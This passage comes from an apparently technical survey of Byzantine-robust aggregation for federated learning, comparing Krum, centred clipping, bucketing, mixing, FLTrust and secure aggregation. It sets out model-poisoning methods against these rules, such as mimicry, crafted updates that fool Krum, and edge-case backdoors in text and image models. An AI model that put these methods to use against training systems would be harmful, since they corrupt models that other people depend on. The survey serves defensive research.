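A suitable rule in this theorem must return the exact honest average when there are no attackers, which Krum does not do. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore propose centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's output, and computes

v + (1/n)·Σ (xᵢ − v)·min{1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖}

Each contribution xᵢ moves the output towards itself by at most τ/n. The server can repeat the step, but once is usually enough. The running time is proportional to n, compared with n² for Krum.

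In the seven-number example, let v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3. If the attackers send two 10s, clipping gives an output of 1.107, compared with 3.59 for the plain average. If they send two 0.85s, no contribution reaches the cap, so the output is 0.979, the same as the plain average, and the defence relies on momentum to reduce these smaller errors.

Methods that look for a central vector can fail even without attackers, which is another reason for the new rule. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. All 16 workers were honest and used one image at a time. Krum and the two kinds of median learned only the two most common classes, which limited their accuracy to 75%. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

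However, the guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It holds only when at most 10% of workers are attackers, a limit that Farhadkhani and colleagues call "clearly sub-optimal". With 51 workers, that allows only five attackers, fewer than half the number used in the MNIST test of A Little Is Enough. The error bound also includes a factor of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce.

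The experiments showed benefits beyond those the guarantee covers. The tests used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, of which either five used A Little Is Enough or 11 used the reversed-gradient attack. Momentum improved nearly all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit a different group with first observing that momentum helps against both attacks, though in that group's tests it helped only some of the rules.

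### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Centred clipping has done less well in more recent tests. In *Bant* (2026), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms from five hospitals. The table gives results for atrial fibrillation as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The two additions to centred clipping average some contributions together before aggregation. Mixing replaces each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours, and bucketing averages random groups of vectors.

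| Method | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 2 of 5 hostile | Reversed gradients, 4 of 5 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 0.772 | 0.154 | 0.014 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.808 | 0.594 | 0.123 |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 0.790 | 0.587 | 0.118 |
| Bant | 0.830 | 0.770 | 0.676 |

In the last column the attackers are in the majority, so no rule that uses only the contributions could be expected to work. Bant also uses trusted data, giving more weight to gradients that lower the loss on 100 public recordings held by the server. The comparison under A Little Is Enough is more informative, because honest hospitals were in the majority. Centred clipping failed there on its own, but mixing or bucketing recovered much of the lost performance. Molodtsov and colleagues, who were testing their own method against its rivals, attribute part of the failure to centred clipping's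 sensitivity to parameter settings. Karimireddy and colleagues had found it stable across a wide range of settings on CIFAR-10.

Momentum is one of several ways to reduce honest noise. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) groups it with SAGA and VR-MARINA, two methods that use earlier gradients to correct new ones. In the hospital tests, VR-MARINA scored only 0.120 without an attack, so a method that reduces noise in theory may still train a neural network badly.

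*PoisonedFL* (2024) observes that many earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because their direction changes between rounds, so it keeps the malicious updates consistent. Averaging over time does not remove a consistent bias, so the defence then depends on how closely the honest vectors agree.

Momentum has nevertheless become a common starting point for new work. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses it with a broad class of aggregation rules, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* combines it with a newer optimiser. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) credits momentum with lowering the ratio of noise to gradient length and countering attacks that build up over many rounds. But it also warns that when workers hold different kinds of data, their momentum vectors drift apart, which can weaken or break robust aggregation.

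## Federated learning with unlike data: honest contributors who look like outliers

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a server while keeping their data. Because each participant trains only on its own data, a children's hospital and a hospice will send different updates even if both are honest and have large samples. Larger mini-batches and momentum reduce random differences between honest updates, but they do not remove differences caused by unlike data. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from the only participant with a certain kind of data, and its distance from the other updates does not show which.

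### Accuracy lost with no attacker present

Suppose seven honest participants hold two kinds of data, so that four submit −1 and three submit +1. Their average is −0.14. Krum with f = 0 compares each contribution with its five nearest neighbours, which gives every −1 a score of 8 and every +1 a score of 12, so it outputs −1. The median is also −1. Both rules ignore three of the seven participants, and they will ignore the same three in the next round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a similar example to explain why rules that are designed to pick a typical contributor can fail when no single participant represents the group.

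They tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They first unbalanced the data so that each digit had about half as many images as the one before, and the most common had 500 times as many as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit, cut the sorted list into equal blocks and gave one block to each worker. About half the workers therefore held only images of the most common digit. All the workers were honest, and there were 20 of them according to the main text but 24 according to the appendix. The first two columns show test accuracy in per cent. The last two come from the mimic attack described below.

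| Rule | No attack, like data | No attack, unlike data | Mimic attack, like data | Mimic attack, unlike data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Krum's fall from 98% to 90% understates the damage because the test images were as unbalanced as the training images. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognised the top three would score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the results for Krum and the two medians to mean that the models learned the top two or three digits and ignored the rest. They had seen a similar failure when workers with identical data used one image at a time. A larger mini-batch fixes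 that failure but not this one, because a worker that holds only sevens will compute a gradient for sevens however many images it uses.

### Copying an honest worker

The mimic attack exploits this weakness. In every round, all the attackers exactly copy the contribution of the same honest worker, so no filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. This gives that worker's data several times its proper weight, which skews the result when workers have unlike data but has almost no effect when their data is similar.

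Karimireddy and colleagues let the attackers watch the honest contributions for roughly one pass through the data to choose a target. The attackers find the direction in which those contributions vary most, then copy the worker whose contributions lie farthest along it.

The test used 25 workers, five of them hostile, and a balanced version of MNIST that the researchers again sorted by digit, so about two of the 20 honest workers held each digit. With these settings, Krum scores each worker on its distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. The copied worker has five exact copies and one honest worker with the same digit close by, so its score includes only 12 long distances, compared with 17 for a worker who holds a different digit. If the long distances are all about equal, the copied worker's score is about 30% lower than the others', and Krum will keep choosing it. Krum's accuracy fell to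 37%, compared with 93% for the plain average, which gives the copied worker a weight of at most six in 25.

### Local model poisoning

Attackers who use mimicry only repeat what an honest worker sent. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead let attackers write their own submissions and search for the most harmful one that the server will accept. They call this local model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, in which a hostile participant trains correctly on false data.

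In their set-up each participant sends its whole updated model, which works in the same way as sending a gradient. The attackers first work out whether each parameter of the shared model would rise or fall in this round if nobody interfered. Let s be the list of these directions, with +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and let w be the model the server has just sent out. The attack on Krum then submits

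w′ = w − λ·s

which moves every parameter the wrong way by the same amount λ. The other attackers submit models very close to w′, which lowers its score. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, Krum counts 78 neighbours, of which 19 can be accomplices, so w′ has to be near only 59 honest models. The attackers start with a large λ and halve it until Krum, which they can run for themselves, selects w′.

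Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on λ, which sets how far the attackers' model is from the current global model w. The limit grows with the distances between honest models and with their distances from w. Unlike data increases these distances, which allows attackers a larger deviation. Noisy gradients have the same effect.

Attackers who cannot see the honest models use the models they would have sent had they been honest. They estimate s from the average of these models and choose λ by running Krum on their own small collection. The attack on the trimmed mean and the median is simpler. For each parameter, the attackers submit values just beyond the most extreme honest value on the harmful side.

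The main tests used moderately unlike data and 100 participants, 20 of them hostile. For MNIST, half the images of each digit went to a particular tenth of the participants. The table gives the share of test images that a neural network got wrong.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Poisoned models, attackers see only their own data | Poisoned models, attackers see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
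| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

An attacker who knew everything about the honest participants raised Krum's error only two points more than one who did not, so keeping updates secret would have given Krum little protection. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Krum's error rose from 16% to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Krum again did worst because it uses one participant's submission unchanged. Fang and colleagues assumed that the server knew exactly how many participants were hostile, which makes the defences look better than they would without that knowledge.

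### Backdoors built on rare inputs

An attacker can make a model commit one particular mistake without changing the rest of its behaviour. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduces "edge-case backdoors", which make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but are very unlikely to appear in the training or test data. The paper reports that careful attackers can plant these backdoors in models for image classification, reading printed text, predicting the next word and classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

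Such an attack barely changes overall accuracy. If one test image in a thousand is of the targeted kind and the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the test set has no such images, accuracy need not fall at all. Here the rare input itself triggers the mistake, whereas the earlier MNIST backdoor needed a bright square in the corner of the image.

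Honest participants are also least able to outweigh an attacker on rare inputs, because few or none of them have examples that teach the right answer. If the server responds by excluding unusual updates more strictly, it will tend to exclude the few honest participants who have such examples. *Attack of the Tails* warns of serious consequences for fairness. It also proves that a model robust to backdoors in general would have to be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Achieving that robustness is itself a major unsolved problem, so aggregation alone is unlikely to provide a complete defence.

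### Bucketing: averaging random groups first

The fixes for ordinary loss of accuracy are meant to make honest contributions more alike before the server applies its rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the contributions each round, averages them in groups of s, and passes the averages to Krum or another rule.

In the example with four −1s and three +1s, a shuffle into groups of two might pair each +1 with a −1. All three averages are then 0, with one −1 left over, and Krum outputs 0. A less lucky shuffle might pair only equal values, leaving just −1s and +1s. But the server shuffles again in every round, so no participant stays in the minority throughout training.

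Averaging contributions in groups of s divides the variance between honest contributions by s, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group, so the hostile share may rise by the same factor. With 25 workers, five attackers and s = 2, up to five of the 13 groups may contain an attacker, or 38% instead of 20%. Five is the most that Krum's condition n ≥ 2f + 3 allows for 13 contributions.

With groups of two (s = 2), Krum's accuracy on the unbalanced digits without an attack rose from 89.9% to 93.3%, and the geometric median's rose from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, Krum improved from 37.3% to only 53.2%, still far behind the plain average, while the geometric median reached 91.2%. The theorem for Krum with bucketing requires that fewer than a quarter of the groups contain an attacker, so it covers groups of two only if fewer than one worker in eight is hostile. It did not cover the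 mimic test, where one worker in five was hostile.

In one test with 20 workers, two attackers trained on images with false labels. Without bucketing, Krum selected one of the attackers in almost every round. The attackers could use the whole dataset, while each honest worker held images of only one or two digits, which probably put the hostile updates nearer the middle than any honest one. With bucketing in groups of two or three, Krum's selections were spread more evenly over the workers.

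### Nearest-neighbour mixing: averaging similar contributions first

Bucketing groups contributions at random, so its result depends partly on chance and its guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) removes the shuffle by replacing each contribution with the average of its n − f nearest contributions, counting itself, and then applying an ordinary robust rule to the results.

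Suppose six honest participants with unlike data submit 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, whose mean is 4, and one attacker mimics the last of them by submitting another 8. With n = 7 and f = 1, Krum outputs 7. Under mixing, each contribution averages six of the seven numbers, leaving out the one farthest from it:

- For 0, 1 and 3, the farthest number is an 8. The other six add up to 24, so each of these contributions becomes 4, the honest mean.
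- For 5, 7 and both 8s, the farthest number is 0. The other six add up to 32, so each of these contributions becomes 5.33.

Krum now chooses between 4 and 5.33. It outputs 5.33 because there are four copies of it, and the error falls from 3 to 1.33. The attacker still influences the result, but every candidate is now a blend of at least five honest contributions, so even a bad choice has a small error. Mixing makes the median slightly worse in this example, because the median of the original numbers is 5.

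Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has a robustness coefficient of κ*, the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ* + 1)

This improves the bound when attackers are few. For 100 contributors and f = 5, Krum's upper bound falls from 6.2 to 3.0. For f = 10, the formula gives 6.7, slightly more than the 6.56 known for Krum alone. The theorem shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers, and no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. However, the constant of 8 makes the bound weak for the shares that most experiments use.

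The experiments are more encouraging. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them hostile, and divided the digits very unevenly among the workers. They ran five attacks, including A Little Is Enough, reversed gradients and mimicry. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

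| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but not its highest accuracy against every attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The best worst-case accuracy is still 19 points below that of training without attackers. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server could stop at that point only if it had its own test data.

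Mixing assumes that the server knows f, that attackers are in the minority, and that the disagreement between honest workers is bounded. It computes the distance between every pair of contributions, so its running time grows with n², as Krum's does.

### Newer variants of Krum on unlike data

In recent comparisons, averaging several contributions has mostly worked better than choosing one. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, tested Krum, multi-Krum and two variants that estimate f, the number of hostile participants, from the data. They used 100 participants, 48 of them hostile, which is the most that Krum's condition allows. The participants trained on MNIST and on tweets labelled as positive or negative, with the data divided fairly evenly in some tests and unevenly in others. Multi-Krum and the researchers' own averaging variant, ArKrum, were more stable than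 the two rules that select a single update. In most cases ArKrum was about as accurate as Krum and multi-Krum, which were given f.

ArKrum first discards extreme distances between updates by comparing them with the median distance. It then sorts the remaining distances from each update to the others and looks for a jump, assuming that hostile updates lie beyond it. Yang and Imam argue that the median must belong to an honest participant because attackers are in the minority, but a member of a minority can still hold the median. When participants' data differ, two groups of honest participants can also produce the same kind of jump. Two of the three attacks tested sent random noise and the third used false labels, so none exploited either weakness.

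Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, compared Krum and multi-Krum with and without mixing, under a protocol that shows the server the distances between gradients but not the gradients. On unlike data, mixing clearly improved both rules when the attackers trained on false labels. Both rules with mixing also did well under the A Little Is Enough attack when the participants fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The 2026 hospital tests by Molodtsov and colleagues, in which mixing and bucketing restored the performance of centred clipping, suggest that the benefit is not specific to Krum.

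Layer-wise Krum runs Krum separately on each layer of the neural network and combines the selected layers, which may come from different participants. This limits attacks that hide a large error in one coordinate, because the attacker can hide it only among the differences within that layer. By the earlier estimate, the largest hidden error in a model with a million parameters is about 1,000 times the normal noise in a coordinate. If the model has ten layers of equal size, layer-wise Krum reduces this to about 316 times the noise.

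Choosing a contribution separately for each layer stops disagreement in one layer from deciding the choice in the others. Participants with different labels often disagree most in a classifier's final layer, since its gradient depends directly on which labels appear in their data. But the rule still adopts a single participant's contribution within each layer, so it can still ignore a minority with unusual data. The assembled update may also be a combination that no honest participant would have computed. Attackers also get a separate chance in every layer, so they can concentrate on the one where honest participants differ most.

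### Why the limit falls below one half

All these rules work only with the contributions, and for such rules unlike data lowers the share of attackers that anybody can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* measures heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. Let gᵢ be the full gradient of honest participant i, without sampling noise, and g the average of these gradients. The participants satisfy the condition if, for every setting of the model's parameters,

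average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖g‖²

G covers disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Earlier theory usually assumed B = 0, which fails even for simple problems. Suppose half the participants have the loss θ²/2, where θ is the model's only parameter, and the other half have a loss that does not depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the average is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. But the variance equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1.

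The paper proves that, if G is above zero, no method can guarantee a bounded error on every problem of this kind unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This fraction can be derived from the robustness coefficient, κ*. If we ignore G, the honest variance may be as large as B²·‖g‖², so the squared error of the aggregation rule may reach κ*·B²·‖g‖². Once κ*·B² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient, and the output can be zero or point the wrong way. Every rule has a κ* of at least f/(n − 2f). Requiring f·B²/(n − 2f) to be less than 1 gives f·(2 + B²) < n, which is the same condition.

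| B² | Limit on the hostile share | Most attackers among 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 |

Below the limit, some error remains however long training lasts. The smallest achievable error is proportional to G²·f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 20 attackers among 100 participants, the factor multiplying G² is 0.33 if B = 0 and 1 if B² = 2. With 24 attackers and B² = 2, the factor is 6.

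In the experiment where each honest worker held examples of a single digit, training failed once attackers made up about a quarter of the workers, even though the server used nearest-neighbour mixing. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The researchers could estimate G and B only roughly for that task, so the result supports the general prediction better than it supports the exact formula.

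Real rules have guarantees only for values of B² well below the theoretical limit. With ten attackers among 100 participants, that limit is 8. The convergence theorem requires κ*·B² < 1, so with Krum's upper bound of 6.56 on κ*, it covers Krum only when B² is below 0.15. Multi-Krum's bound of 2.62 raises this to 0.38.

If the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once, all the honest gradients reach zero at the same point, so G is zero and the minimum error disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum in this case, provided B² is small enough for the share of attackers. In their tests on digits, making the network larger also reduced B².

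### FLTrust: comparing updates with the server's own

A server can avoid these limits if it has some trustworthy data. Fang and colleagues tested a direct way of using such data. Before applying a robust rule, the server removes the models that most increase the loss on a validation set. This worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the server's data to judge the direction of each update. The server collects a small, clean "root dataset" and computes its own update g₀ from it in every round. It gives each participant's update gᵢ a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. The rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending a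 very long vector.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0).

| Participant | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Honest B | (3, −4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.60, −0.80) |
| Honest C, with unusual data | (−1, 3) | −0.32 | 0 | none |
| Attacker | (−100, 0) | −1 | 0 | none |

The result is (0.66, 0.02), which is close to the direction the server expected. The attacker has no effect, and neither has C.

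Cao and colleagues report that a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples was enough for FLTrust. On one version of MNIST, a network trained with FLTrust misclassified 4% of test images, the same as plain averaging without attackers, even when 60% of the participants were hostile and had designed their attack for FLTrust. On the same data, the local model poisoning attack of Fang and colleagues raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%. However, this version of MNIST spread the digits evenly over the participants, so these figures are little evidence of how either method handles unlike data. They do show that local model poisoning can ruin Krum even when honest participants hold similar data.

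FLTrust needs no honest majority, but its root dataset must be clean and, as Cao and colleagues found, must not diverge too much from the participants' combined data. The second condition is hard to meet in a federation that exists because nobody can collect the data centrally. If the server's hundred examples leave out the kind of data that C holds, C can be honest in every round and still have no influence on the model.

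## Federated learning in deployment: how many attackers to expect and what the server can see

Before running Krum, the operator has to choose f, the largest number of attackers to allow for. Krum also needs the distances between individual contributions. Researchers control both the number of attackers and the server's access to contributions in a laboratory test, but the operator of a deployed system has to guess how many attackers there are. Many federated systems also deliberately hide individual contributions from the server, and privacy rules may require this.

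### How many participants an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual assumptions with real deployments, which it divides into two kinds. In cross-device learning, the participants are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server samples a small fraction of them each round. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round.

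In earlier research on untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, 20% to 50% of the participants were usually hostile. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic if the attacker only feeds false data to the app, and at most 0.01% if the attacker has to break into the device and rewrite the update. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of the participants would take 250 million phones. At their figure of about $25 per phone, that would cost over $6 billion. Even 0.01% means 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, plus engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much access could probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

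These limits come from surveys and discussions with practitioners, not from counts of compromised devices, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The limits are also of little use for small federations, where one hostile hospital among ten is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts, professional maintenance and the threat of prosecution make participants in such federations unlikely to rewrite their updates, so they did not test that attack there.

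### Averaging and norm limits when attackers are rare

The cross-device experiments simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, and the server sampled 25 to 50 of them per round. The table shows test accuracy in per cent under plain averaging, taken from the paper's introduction. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% hostile | Rewritten updates, 0.01% hostile |
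|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for false data and 2 for rewritten updates. Either way, Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is "highly robust" in production.

That overstates how well averaging holds up, because the recorded accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. An attacker who can rewrite updates can send an enormous vector, which wrecks the model the first time the server samples that device. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% of them hostile, the server samples a hostile one about once in 200 rounds. The last column therefore partly measures how good the model was before the first attack. A server could recover that model only if it had kept a copy and could tell that the later ones were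 worse. The paper also argues that a fall in FEMNIST accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially and be hard to notice.

The case for a norm limit is stronger. The server chooses a maximum length τ, shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction, and averages the results. With 50 participants, each attacker can contribute at most τ/50 to the average. In the seven-number example with τ = 1.3, the attackers' two values of 10 are each reduced to 1.3, and the average is 1.107 instead of 3.59. If the attackers send −10 instead, the average is 0.364, so the step is much too short but still in the right direction. The calculation takes about as long as plain averaging.

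When up to 1% of participants were hostile, norm limits, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while the norm limit lost up to 5 points, because an attacker can still shift the model a little each time the server samples it. At 10% hostile, however, the attacks on FEMNIST reduced accuracy more with the trimmed mean than with the norm limit.

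Robust rules can also reduce accuracy more than the attacks they prevent. On CIFAR-10, with no attackers and 1,000 participants whose data differed, averaging and the norm limit both reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum's loss of about 40 points is four times the largest loss in the table above. Multi-Krum lost little accuracy, but it compares every pair of updates, and a production server may sample 5,000 participants in a round, which gives about 12.5 million pairs.

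These conclusions cover only untargeted attacks. A backdoor on rare inputs, as in *Attack of the Tails*, barely affects overall accuracy, so good accuracy under a norm limit is no evidence that such a backdoor is absent.

More recent attacks do more damage, but at much higher attacker shares. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that does not require hostile participants to coordinate. In one test on the Purchase dataset, the server sampled 100 of 10,000 participants per round and used SignGuard, another robust rule. The attack cut accuracy by 22 points when 5% of participants were hostile and by 73 points when 20% were. Robust rules can therefore fail badly when attackers are numerous. But the attackers still have to get into the devices, and 5% is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for rewritten updates.

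### A limit that has to hold in every round

When the server samples participants, f must bound the number of attackers in the sample rather than in the population, and that number varies by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that this bound has to hold in every round. If a sample contains more than f attackers even once, they can control the output in that round, and the convergence guarantee fails. In the extreme case, the server samples one participant at a time, and any attacker it draws controls the whole step.

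With 20 participants in the sample, Krum's condition n ≥ 2f + 3 allows at most eight attackers (f = 8). The table shows how often the server would draw nine or more by chance from a large population.

| Hostile share of the population | Average number in a sample of 20 | Rounds with nine or more | Expected number in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.006% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.0% | 10 |
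| 30% | 6 | 11.3% | 113 |

If 30% of the client population is hostile, attackers exceed the limit of a rule that tolerates 40% in about one round in nine. If 10% is hostile, they almost never exceed it in a single round, but a run of 1,000 rounds still has a 6% chance of at least one failure.

Krum can still reject hostile contributions when there are more than f of them. With f = 8, it scores each contribution by its distances to its ten nearest neighbours. If nine attackers send identical vectors, each vector has only eight copies, so its score includes its distances to two honest contributions, and Krum still rejects it if those distances are large. With ten attackers, each hostile vector has nine copies and only one distant honest neighbour. Each honest contribution then has a distant hostile neighbour too, and its distances to the other nine honest contributions add to its score. Krum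 therefore selects one of the identical vectors, however far away they are. At a hostile share of 30%, ten or more attackers appear in 4.8% of rounds. Multi-Krum with m = n − f fails with only nine attackers, because it averages 12 contributions and only 11 are honest, so the average includes at least one hostile vector.

The hostile share varies less in a larger sample, so the server can allow for a smaller share of attackers. If 10% of the population is hostile, a server that samples 100 participants and sets f at 23 (23% of the sample) will sample more than f attackers about as rarely as one that samples 20 and sets f at 8 (40%). The larger sample lowers the minimum κ* for any rule from 2 to 0.43, which permits a much better guarantee, but the server has to compare 4,950 pairs of contributions instead of 190.

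### What a wrong f costs

The average number of attackers per round is too low a value for f. If 10% of the population is hostile and the server samples 20 clients, the average is two, but about a third of rounds contain three or more. In those rounds, Multi-Krum with m = 18 must include at least one hostile vector, and a single enormous one is enough to ruin the model.

Setting f at 8 avoids this but discards honest work. If 0.1% of participants are hostile, 98% of samples contain no attackers, and multi-Krum with m = 12 discards eight honest contributions in each of those rounds. These are the contributions farthest from the rest, so participants with unusual data are excluded most often. The guarantee also weakens, as the upper bound on multi-Krum's κ* rises from 2.62 for f = 2 to 17.26 for f = 8.

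A norm limit makes a low f less dangerous because it bounds the length of any hostile vector that gets into the average. The server could set f for a typical bad round and rely on the norm limit in the rare worse ones. The formal guarantee would not hold in those rounds, but a single such round would no longer be enough to destroy the model.

### Sybil attacks

All these calculations count identities, and one attacker can register many of them, which is called a Sybil attack. If a federation has 100 honest members and accepts new accounts freely, an attacker who opens 100 accounts makes up half of it, and no rule that uses only the contributions can work. Krum is particularly vulnerable because it favours identical contributions.

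Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already prevent an attacker from running millions of fake accounts. They argue that a provider that cannot prevent this should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. The low estimates for f therefore depend on a separate system that makes it hard to create many identities. Signatures, such as those in ACFA, do not make this hard, because one person can hold any number of signing keys.

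### Secure aggregation hides what Krum needs

A curious server can sometimes reconstruct a participant's training examples from a single update. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

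Suppose A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 3. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 12, and B and C on 25. A sends 5 + 40 + 12 = 57, B sends 7 − 40 + 25 = −8, and C sends 3 − 12 − 25 = −34. Each number looks random on its own, but they add up to 15, the true sum. Participants also hold pieces of one another's secrets so that the server can still recover the sum if somebody drops out.

The random numbers hide an attacker's update as well as everyone else's. If A submits 10,000 instead of 5, the server sees only that the total is too large. Krum cannot run, because the server can no longer compute the distances between updates.

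Norm limits are easier to combine with secure aggregation because each update's length can be checked without reference to the others. A participant can prove that its hidden update is short enough without revealing it. ELSA, ACORN, EIFFeL and RoFL enforce such limits on hidden updates. Krum has to compare every pair of updates while they stay hidden, which requires a much more complex protocol.

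### Computing distances on hidden updates

Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, run multi-Krum in this way with a single server. Their scheme relies on secret sharing, in which a participant hides its data among the coefficients of a polynomial, together with random numbers, and gives each other participant the polynomial's value at one point. A few of these values, called shares, reveal nothing, but enough of them determine the whole polynomial. A round has six steps:

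1. Each participant rounds its update to whole numbers, cuts it into K pieces and publishes short commitments, which bind it to those values without revealing them.
2. It hides the pieces in one polynomial in their normal order and in a second polynomial in reverse order, and sends every other participant a share of each. The recipients check the shares against the commitments.
3. For every pair of updates, each participant subtracts one update's shares from the other's, multiplies the results from the two polynomials, adds random noise and sends the answer to the server.
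4. The server reconstructs the product polynomial and reads the squared distance from one of its coefficients. An error-correcting code allows for a limited number of false answers.
5. The server runs multi-Krum on the distances and announces which participants it has selected.
6. The participants add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers the sum from the totals.

The fourth step works because of the reversed order. Suppose two updates differ by 3 in the first piece and 4 in the second, so their squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. Ignoring the random terms, the two polynomials for the difference are 3 + 4x and 4 + 3x. Their product is 12 + 25x + 12x², and the coefficient of x is the squared distance. The scheme adds noise to every other coefficient, so the server learns nothing from them.

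The server still learns the final sum and the distance between every pair of updates. The distances determine the shape of the set of updates, though not its position or orientation, so the server can see which participants have similar updates and which are outliers. Krum would reveal more because it outputs one participant's complete update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Multi-Krum avoids this by releasing only a sum.

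Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare the amount of data sent under their scheme, ByzSecAgg, and the earlier BREA. Their largest setting has 1,000 participants, of whom up to 100 may be Byzantine, 100 may pool what they see and 200 may drop out. For a network with 21.8 million parameters, their formulas give about 22 billion numbers sent per participant with BREA and 220 million with ByzSecAgg, a hundredfold reduction but still about ten times the size of an unprotected update. The comparison covers only communication, so it provides no new evidence on how well multi-Krum resists attacks.

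### Several servers with one secret multiplier

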